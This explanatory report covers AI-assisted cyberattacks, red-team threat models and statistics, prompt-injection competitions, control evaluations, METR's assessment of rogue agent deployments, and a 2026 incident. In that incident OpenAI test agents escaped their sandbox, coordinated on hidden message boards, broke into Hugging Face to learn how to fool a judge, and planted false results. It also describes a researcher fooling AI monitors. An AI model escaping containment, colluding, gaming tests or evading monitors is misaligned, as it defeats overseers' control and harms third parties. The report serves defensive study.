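A threat model that classifies attackers by skill assumes that skill takes years to acquire. An attacker could always try to hire an expert, but the expert might refuse or keep the stolen goods, as in the office-safe example. AI agents don't keep the stolen goods, and the two agents in the OALABS logs refused only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions.

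When anyone can use an AI agent to break into systems for $50 per successful break-in, an attacker's own skill is a much weaker guide to which attacks are possible. Anthropic found that investigators also can no longer reliably tell who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is.

Whether AI moves an attacker into a higher class depends on how the scheme defines its classes. RAND defines its classes largely by resources, so AI can make attackers more capable without changing their class. The $5,000 campaign took several weeks and, if one person ran it, fits OC2, the class for lone professionals with up to $10,000. Even OC1's $1,000 would pay for about 240 attempts at the campaign's average cost, with about 20 successes if the targets were similar. A company that set its defences by RAND's 2024 feasibility scores could therefore be underprotected even if it chose the right class.

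The Defense Science Board instead defined its tiers by what attackers do with weaknesses. By that measure, the French-speaking activist belongs at least in Tier III, with attackers who discover new weaknesses. If the activist could previously use only known ones, AI raised them by at least one tier.

An attacker's own skill still matters when using AI agents, particularly after the break-in. In Anthropic's cases, people still largely chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from stolen data, and several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that the sophistication of attackers' work with AI varied widely depending on how much they already knew.

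The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a similar range of AI use among three attackers studied by the security company TrendAI. One used a platform with 44 agents to test at least 19 organisations. Another directed the attack personally and used AI to help with planning and building tools. The third, an experienced operator, used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns in ten months. A threat model that covered only fully automated attacks would leave out the last two.

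AI developers can close an attacker's account, but this does not always end the attacker's access. The novice and the activist both used access stolen from paying customers. Attackers can also download open models. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a CSET analyst who describes these models as similarly capable and cheaper, though potentially harder to set up.

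A threat model can still include a low-skilled attacker if it specifies the tools as well as the person. "Someone with no hacking experience, $5,000 and the best agents available in October 2026" is a usable description, but it will need revising when better or cheaper agents appear.

### Old weaknesses, more attacks

The best evidence against a dramatic change comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend against cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy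 to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

TrendAI similarly concluded that attackers were still "looking for unlocked doors", but could now try thousands at once. Anthropic found that none of its cases depended on an entirely new kind of technique. The activist's discovery is consistent with this, because a flaw can be new even when attackers have exploited similar ones for years.

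These findings are reassuring for organisations that already follow good practice, but less so for those that left an old weakness unrepaired because nobody was likely to look for it. The NCSC warns that agents can find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. If many organisations haven't taken the precautions, preventable attacks can still cause much more harm than before.

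NCSC's forecasts have a mixed record. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, it expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, which matches what it later observed. It also expected that only highly capable states would use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term, which is harder to judge because "full potential" has no clear limit. But Anthropic reports that a method of running autonomous attacks, which it had documented in a suspected state campaign in November 2025, had spread by September 2026 to every class of attacker it investigated.

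The situation was also changing quickly. As of 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise in attacks, but this may not contradict the earlier account, because those attacks used familiar weaknesses. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in leading models had changed the risk for all organisations.

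### The attackers nobody sees

Investigators learned about many of these attackers because the attackers made mistakes. The novice kept his logs on someone else's server, and the users of Cairn left their panels open. Hackers also accidentally exposed the logs that Cisco Talos studied, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Snorre saw no obvious state activity on the panels but assumes that state hackers know how to secure them. The evidence therefore probably overrepresents careless attackers, and nobody can use it to estimate what share of AI-assisted attackers are novices.

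The published cases also omit novices who tried and failed. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones. As with the historical failures, nobody can work out from these cases how often novices succeed.

The cases also lack a comparison group. Lapsus$ broke into large companies before such agents existed, so a novice's success with an agent does not by itself establish uplift. The OALABS logs are more informative because they record which steps the agent carried out, but they don't show whether the attacker would have found another way in, or a human partner, without it.

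Companies that sell security products also have an interest in making attackers seem dangerous. NorForge, for example, specialises in confining AI agents. In *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, the market research firm Forrester complains of "security vendor hype" about AI-powered attacks. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, since reports of misuse embarrass the company but also advertise its models' capabilities.

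Reuters itself checked the hacker's records from the $5,000 campaign and identified victims, several of which acknowledged an incident. This is good evidence that the break-ins happened but much weaker evidence about the hacker's skill, because the victims could not tell how much of the agents' work the hacker could have done alone.

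## How a red team stands in for an attacker

The hacker behind the $5,000 campaign could fail nine times out of ten and still break into more than 100 companies. A red team that attacks one company for an afternoon is a poor substitute for that hacker, even if its members are far more skilled. To stand in for a real attacker, a red team needs comparable access to the model, number of attempts, time, expertise, tools and knowledge of the defence.

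### From a class to a budget

An attacker class usually specifies only part of this budget. Suppose a company wants to test its AI office assistant against an OC2 attacker, RAND's category for a lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. The testers have to decide the rest, and the settings below are only one reasonable choice.

| Part of the budget | What the testers decide | Setting for this attacker |
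|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether the team can only send text or can also inspect the model's internal workings | Can email the company's staff, and can buy the same assistant to practise on |
| Attempts | How many attacks the team may try, and what happens after a failure | Unlimited on the practice copy, but about 20 emails to the company before someone notices |
| Hours | How long the team may keep working | 120 hours over three weeks |
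| Expertise | Whom to hire | One experienced hacker |
| Tools | What the team may buy or build | Software and AI agents costing up to $10,000 |
| Knowledge of the defence | What the company tells the team about its safeguards | Whatever the assistant's maker has published |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Attackers with the most access can see all of the model's internal numbers and calculate how a change to the input would affect the output. Attackers at the middle level can only send inputs and see the probabilities the model gives to possible words. Those with the least access see only the finished text, as most customers of a commercial chatbot do.

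A practice copy of the target can matter more than the number of attacks on the real one. OpenAI gave *GPT-Red*, its automated attacker, a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red did most of its work in the simulation, trying many messages there before it attacked the real agent. It then achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

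### The coverage rule

A passed test supports conclusions only about attackers who are no stronger than the testers in any part of the budget. If the testers' budget is (*t*₁, …, *t*₆) and an attacker's is (*a*₁, …, *a*₆), the test covers the attacker only if *a*ᵢ ≤ *t*ᵢ for every *i*. Extra strength in one part of the testers' budget does not make up for a shortage in another.

Suppose two experts spend 40 hours attacking a filter without knowing how it works, and fail. Their failure is evidence that a less skilled outsider with 20 hours would also fail, but not that a novice with 400 hours would, or a former employee who helped design the filter. Hiring a third expert would not change this. Expertise also comes in different kinds, so the failure of people skilled at one kind of attack is not evidence about people skilled at another.

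A successful attack by the testers shows what attackers could do if they at least match the testers in access and every other resource. If the testers needed to see the model's internal numbers, their success does not show that an ordinary customer could repeat the attack.

A company can cover several attackers by giving its testers the most of each resource that any of them would have, such as 400 hours and a full description of the filter. If the filter holds, the result would cover both the novice and the former employee, provided the testers have the former employee's skills. But if the testers break the filter, the company still has to work out which of the two could have done the same.

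### How persistence changes the result

Even an attacker of the kind a test covers may succeed where the testers failed, because the testers may have been unlucky. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.5 percent, that chance is 4.9 percent for 10 attempts, 39 percent for 100, and 99.3 percent for 1,000.

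Testers can use the same formula to interpret a test with no successes. If the true success rate were 1 percent, 300 attempts would all fail only about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. Zero successes in 300 attempts therefore puts the rate below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

However, an attacker who also made 300 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If a red team makes only as many attempts as the attacker would, and fails every time, it has shown very little about whether the attacker would fail. To be 95 percent confident that the attacker's overall chance of success is below 10 percent, the testers need to make about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker would, and fail every time. For an attacker who makes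 1,000 attempts, that is more than 28,000.

All this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects the next, but usually neither is true. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on an agent that ran on a 2024 version of Claude. Testers planted instructions in the data the agent read to try to make it carry out five harmful or unwanted tasks. The average success rate was 57 percent on the first attempt and 80 percent after 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been almost 100 percent. Some tasks were much harder than others, and repeated attempts helped less with the harder ones.

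Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this variation by giving each harmful request its own chance of success. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If a share *S*(*n*) of the requests has succeeded at least once after *n* attempts each, they predict the share after a larger number *N* as:

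*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Testers estimate α from the attempts they have already made. A low α means many requests have almost no chance of success, so further attempts add little. Suppose 60 percent of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts each. The formula predicts 84 percent after 1,000 attempts if α is 0.4, but only 68 percent if α is 0.1.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the best attack depended on how many attempts the attacker made. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did better on the first attempt, but another was ahead by the fifteenth. A test that allows one attempt per request could therefore lead a developer to concentrate on the wrong method.

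Attackers can also learn from failure. GPT-Red's developers found that, given the same number of tries, an AI attacker succeeded more often when it could see the result of each try before writing the next than when it made independent tries. This advantage grew with the number of tries. Defenders can learn too. If the company's staff notice the tenth suspicious email and block the sender, the remaining ten attempts will fail.

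### Attacks that respond to the defence

Many developers test a defence with a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and looks for ways around it. To measure the difference, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop outsiders from planting instructions in data that a model reads.

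Nasr and colleagues tested published defences, choosing for each one the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. They used several automated methods that revise an attack in response to the results, and held a competition with more than 500 people. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Two defences that had let through as few as 1 percent of fixed attacks let through more than 95 percent of adaptive ones.

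An attack can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence called MELON relies partly on a check that attackers are not supposed to know about. An automated attack on it succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the check and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of the design. Keeping the red team ignorant would have made MELON look better, though MELON would still have failed most of the time.

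CAISI found a similar gap when it worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to design attacks for the 2024 Claude model. On tasks the testers had not used to develop the attacks, the best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time and the best new one 81 percent. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's workplace.

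Neither result shows how often a weak attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. They accept that filters can block unsophisticated attackers. A filter that fails against their methods may still stop most people who have only $1,000 and a few days.

The human testers were also strong as a group. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while at least one person succeeded in each scenario. The five hundred testers are a reasonable stand-in for everyone on the internet who might attack a popular chatbot, but they are much less like a single OC2 hacker, who has to find a working attack alone.

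### A competition with 464 attackers

A larger public competition shows in more detail what a crowd can do. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed it with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*. The security company Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people spent up to three weeks attacking agents based on 13 AI models by planting instructions in material such as emails, web pages and software files. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a particular harmful action and did not reveal this to the user in its final answer.

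The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The participants had more information than most real attackers. They could read the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to make it take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. But this reasoning covers only what the participants knew, not how much effort they made. The prizes came to about $86 per participant, and someone hoping to steal millions could spend far more time on an attack. When the competition ended, successes were still rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants had probably not run out of ideas.

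The 0.5 percent average also hides large differences between scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final analysis. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attacks, but 24 had none. Uneven effort may explain part of this gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others. An attacker who could choose among them would pick the easy ones, so the average would understate that attacker's chances.

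Skill was unevenly distributed too. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked in several scenarios and on several models with only small changes. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 original scenarios and on nine models. In four of the families, a single participant had written all the attacks, a different person in each case. A developer that hired ten of the 464 participants at random would have had only about an 8 percent chance of getting any of those four people. Others might have discovered the same attacks later, but a small red team of average ability can easily miss attacks that an unusually skilled attacker would find.

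After the competition, the researchers took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore get a reassuring score whether or not the model can resist a determined attacker.

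CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions because participants adjust to their targets, as real attackers do. The results need frequent updating. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan held five more rounds between early 2026 and August, followed by a three-week contest against agents set up as they are in real products. Those agents should be closer to what outsiders can attack in practice.

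### An AI model as the red team

Competitions take weeks to organise, and developers want to test models during training. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red by having it attack a group of other models while they learned to resist it. This used about as much computing power as a late stage of training for OpenAI's main models.

In scenarios from the 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded substantially more often than human participants. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans even when it could not test its attacks on the target first. OpenAI says people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

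GPT-Red has more access than most outside attackers in some ways and less in others. It often sees the probabilities that the target model gives to possible words, which users of a finished product usually don't. But it can alter only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. Testing with GPT-Red therefore doesn't show whether a model would resist an attacker who controls both an email and a web page that the model reads, or one who has stolen an employee's password.

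OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its most resistant model at the time. When OpenAI then replayed human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, none worked. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, fewer than 4 percent succeeded. On sets of difficult attacks, tasks and settings that OpenAI had held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89 percent of attacks, depending on the set.

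The perfect score is the least informative of these results because people wrote those attacks to target older models. The other results are more useful, but GPT-Red helped produce both the training and much of the test. Holding back some tasks shows whether the defence extends to new situations, but it cannot reveal a kind of attack that GPT-Red never invents. However, the tests with newly written attacks left out the other safeguards that GPT-5.6 would have in a product, so real attackers might succeed less often.

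### Choices hidden in software

When testers use ready-made software, its designers decide part of what the simulated attacker can do. CSET's review of red-teaming tools describes a range from fixed benchmarks to flexible frameworks. A benchmark sends a prepared set of prompts and calculates a score. This is convenient, but the simulated attacker cannot change course after a refusal, and it gains no new techniques until someone updates the software.

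A flexible framework, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, lets testers define their own attacker, but they have to supply the attacks and write code. People who cannot program may be limited to what the designers built in. Suppose a bank asks former fraud investigators to test its chatbot. If the software requires programming, the bank may have to replace them with programmers who know little about fraud, and the test will then represent a different attacker.

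Red-teaming software often also determines which attacks count as successful. More than half of the tools CSET examined used an AI model to judge the target's answers, and none had built-in support for human judges. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable these AI judgements were.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

*Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a comparison in which one attack method scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The higher-scoring method generated 392 answers to each request and, in effect, succeeded if at least one was harmful. The other method generated one answer to each request. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 percent of the time, so the two scores do not show which method is better.

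The researchers then sent undisguised harmful requests to an old Llama 2 model. When they repeated each request 50 times at a setting that makes answers more varied, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88 percent success for the best of 17 specialised attack methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the apparent success of such methods may come from repetition.

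A judge's mistakes can also create a false difference between two models. If α now stands for the true success rate, the expected score is:

score = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures the judge wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks on two models actually succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80 percent of the answers from each model correctly. For the first model, it recognises 90 percent of the successes but also counts 30 percent of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60 percent. For the second model, those figures are 76 and 16 percent, so the measured rate is 46 percent. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

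SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist planted instructions, has scored very differently against different attackers. One of those scores comes from *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents devised automated attack methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

| Test of SecAlign | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | A fixed set of attacks | 2% |
| Nasr and colleagues | An automated search that revised its attacks | 96% |
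| *Claudini* | Automated methods with full access to the model's internal numbers | 100% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | People who, in most scenarios, also had to hide the attack from the user | Below 8.5% |

SecAlign did not become safer between the third test and the fourth. The attackers in *Claudini* only had to make the model produce a particular word, while competition participants had to make it take a harmful action. The competition's rate also counted every attempt, including drafts that they never submitted for judging. Across all 13 models, 3.2 percent of attempts succeeded, but 12.8 percent of submitted attacks did. Both figures are correct, but comparing one model's rate per attempt with another's rate per submitted attack could easily mislead a reader.

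A fair comparison would give the same attackers the same budget against each model and use the same rules for success. Developers could then rank the models, but the ranking would apply only to that kind of attacker.

### Attackers who are too mathematical

Some security researchers complain that tests often make the attacker unrealistically strong. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) contrast the sophisticated attacks in research papers with the simple tactics of actual criminals. A gradient, calculated from a model's internal numbers, shows which small change to an input would most affect the output. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to be precise and to account for what an attack costs.

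After testing more than 100 AI products, Microsoft's red team reported in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods and sometimes better. Gradient methods take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. The team recommends starting with simple attacks and attacking the whole product, including its databases and ordinary software. Its testers also sometimes play users who cause a failure by accident.

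*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six attack types studied were possible in some real systems, but research papers often assumed that attackers could alter more training data or send more queries than companies would allow. Grosse and colleagues still think companies need defences, because some attacks work with little altered data or few queries.

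*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same complaint about software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders cannot see the software's internal numbers, and the paper notes that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade detection. This lack of reported cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because victims cannot report evasions they never notice.

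Making testers too strong does less harm than making them too weak, provided the defence passes. A model that resists people with full access and unlimited queries should also resist people who try the same things with less access and fewer queries. But research attackers are rarely stronger than real ones in every respect. They may know everything about the model but not be allowed to telephone an employee or attack the database beside it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on traditional ones. The AI teams did not report scanning systems or exploiting ordinary software weaknesses, and none of the traditional teams reported attacking an AI component. A system could therefore pass both kinds of test without facing an attacker who combines the two.

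A red team that is stronger than real attackers causes more trouble when the defence fails than when it holds. The company might spend its money on stopping an attack that needs access no outsider has, and fail to prevent a simpler one. It can reduce this risk by asking the testers to repeat a successful attack with fewer queries, less information or a less experienced person.

The two sides of the dispute agree on several points. Nasr and colleagues, who argue for testing against very strong attackers, found gradient methods unreliable against language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. Like Microsoft, they also value human testers. The remaining disagreement is mainly about resources, and it depends on what the test is for. A developer that wants to know whether a new defence works in principle needs the strongest attacker it can find, while a company deciding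 which weakness to repair first needs to know what its likely attackers have the resources to do.

In 2022, inventing a new mathematical attack required specialised training, so most criminals had good reason to choose simpler attacks. The agents in *Claudini* now automate much of that work, and anyone can download an open model and inspect its internal numbers. Criminals may still prefer simple attacks while those continue to work, but a lack of mathematical training is no longer a good reason to exclude them from a test.

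## Control evaluations and the model as attacker

In a control evaluation, the red team plays the AI model instead of an outsider. To do this, it usually either instructs or further trains the model under test to misbehave, or has a person decide what a hostile model would do.

Suppose a company wants a new model to write software for its internal systems. An older, weaker model will read every change, and engineers have time to inspect ten changes a day. The testers tell the new model to do its normal work but also to hide a flaw in the code that it could exploit later. They then count how often the older model and the engineers catch the flaw.

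### What testers assume about the model

The testers assume the model is hostile because nobody can yet reliably predict what it would do with a real opportunity to cause harm. If the safeguards hold against a hostile model, the company can use the model without knowing whether it would cause harm.

Testers also have to assume how capable the model is, including how well it can find flaws in software and make sabotage look like an honest mistake. Then they decide what it knows about the safeguards. A model that works on the company's own code may come across the monitor's instructions, so a cautious tester gives the stand-in attacker a copy of them.

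A company may run thousands of copies of one model, so testers need to judge whether the copies would cooperate. If copies review each other's work, two hostile copies could approve each other's flaws, which a test with a single copy can't detect.

Finally, the testers choose whom to trust. In the example, they trust the engineers and the older model, which they consider too weak to carry out sabotage. But a weaker model may fail to understand what a stronger one is doing, and a busy engineer may approve a change after a quick look. The test does not cover engineers who deliberately help the stronger model.

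### A hostile stand-in can still be too weak

Assuming that the model is hostile is the most pessimistic assumption testers can make about whether it will attack. This doesn't make the whole test cautious, because the risk also depends on how likely an attack is to succeed, and testers measure that using a stand-in for a hostile model.

Suppose sabotage takes three steps, and the monitor has an independent 90 percent chance of catching the stand-in at each one. The stand-in would complete all three undetected one time in 1,000 (0.1^3). If the real model hides its work better, so that the monitor has only a 50 percent chance of catching it at each step, it would succeed one time in eight (0.5^3). Even if the real model attempted sabotage on only one occasion in 100, it would succeed on one occasion in 800. The test would therefore underestimate the risk, even though it assumed that the model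 attempts sabotage on every occasion.

A model standing in for the attacker can be too weak for ordinary reasons. The developer may have tested an earlier version, or given it an afternoon when the real attacker will have months. A model that has learned to refuse hacking requests may also play a hacker badly. As with any red team, a passing result applies only to attackers that are no stronger than the testers in any respect.

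A human stand-in has different faults. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a model trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But current models write out their reasoning when they work on hard problems, and a monitor can read it. With similar access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

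METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. The researcher was probably a better strategist than those models and could also think in private, which the models could not do on hard tasks. The conclusion will hold only as long as models need to write down their reasoning and the monitors interpret it correctly.

### METR's assessment of four AI companies

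That exercise was one source for a wider study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a group of agents that operates on its own and that people have not approved or do not know about. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR looked for evidence of motive, which a control evaluation would assume.

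On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality and a capable attacker could disable or fool them.

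METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. This reassurance depended mainly on the agents' limited abilities, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

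The study had access that outsiders rarely get, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. But any company could have left the pilot without the public knowing, and could remove confidential details from the report. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor particularly relevant.

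backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces a summary in which METR describes its subject as agents "intentionally causing harm within an AI company". Events at OpenAI soon raised the question of whether that description was broad enough.

### How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a known software weakness and has to develop a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work.

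The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they could all install software through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, these controls balanced security against usefulness based on the company's "understanding of the threat at the time". The shared service had already caused trouble for two months.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | OpenAI's response |
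|---|---|---|
| 8 May | In training, an agent tried to reach the internet through the service and failed | None reported |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving each other notes in the service | None reported |
| By 26 May | Agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the service | Staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop |
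| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents made the service unavailable | Staff took it offline, fixed known flaws and removed the agents' access |
| 8 July | A day after tests resumed, agents set up new message boards and reached the internet again | None until an alert on 19 July |

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used passwords that other people had accidentally published and flaws they discovered in the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories.

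Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events and attributed them to an autonomous system running on an unknown model. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

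On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own research systems led to a closer investigation. The next day, staff found Hugging Face passwords in files the agents had stored, and some matched passwords that Hugging Face knew had been stolen. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, and within days it stopped using and training the model mainly responsible, an internal research model trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was responsible for a smaller part of the activity.

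### A test the agents could not pass

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed study of the agents' behaviour. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

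Many of these agents had tasks that were probably unsolvable. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret answer to any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated judge would check how they got each answer. They started large joint projects to deceive this judge, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the judge worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they had already calculated.

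OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues checked the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 cited getting information about the judge or access to it, and 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts. In both cases, the agents were trying to pass a test. The precise numbers are uncertain because an AI model classified the reasons and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

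### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had anticipated that a model might misbehave, but it assumed a weaker and more solitary attacker than the model turned out to be. Its controls were meant to prevent unauthorised use of the network, and Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that AI developers had long expected an incident of this kind.

The agents' isolation depended on a piece of ordinary software having no flaw they could find, but they found several that its maker did not know about. By 6 July, OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew of, and two days later agents had another way out. Fixing known flaws works well against attackers who can only use published ones, but these agents could discover their own.

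The number of agents made this more dangerous. Suppose each agent has an independent 1 in 500 chance of finding a way out. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998^1200, or about 91 percent. If the agents are separate, two or three will probably escape. If they share a message board, the first to succeed can show the others how.

To help others learn something about the judge, some agents also ended their own runs early or risked making their own tasks impossible to complete. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI thinks this behaviour arose partly because it had trained models to work together using an official tool, and some agents then learned to improvise their own channels. The research model was in training while earlier agents were using the first message board. OpenAI missed the significance of those messages, so it may have let training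 reinforce the habit.

Wijk and colleagues found no agents that tried to alert a human about the other copies, although a company might hope that some would. Between three and six considered it. Several agents complained to the message board instead.

More broadly, OpenAI says other organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated cyber operations need continuous human direction, proceed one step at a time or are limited by how much a human attacker can keep track of. Google DeepMind's cost estimates for cyberattacks, for example, measured every phase in a human specialist's working days. Those estimates are of little use for an attacker that can pursue hundreds of lines of work at once and continue through the weekend.

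The staff OpenAI trusted to respond to alerts were another weak point. On 27 June the monitoring raised an alert, and staff correctly traced it to the test and its message board, but they let the test continue. A control evaluation that counted every alert as a success would have given the safeguards a perfect score for that day. To measure whether the safeguards would have stopped the agents, testers would have had to include the staff and observe how they acted on the alert.

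The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on an AI model to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and about $400,000 worth of computing. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no evidence that the model lied but could not rule that out.

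About 7 percent of the records contained false results that agents had inserted while practising how to deceive the judge. The false results that investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to find.

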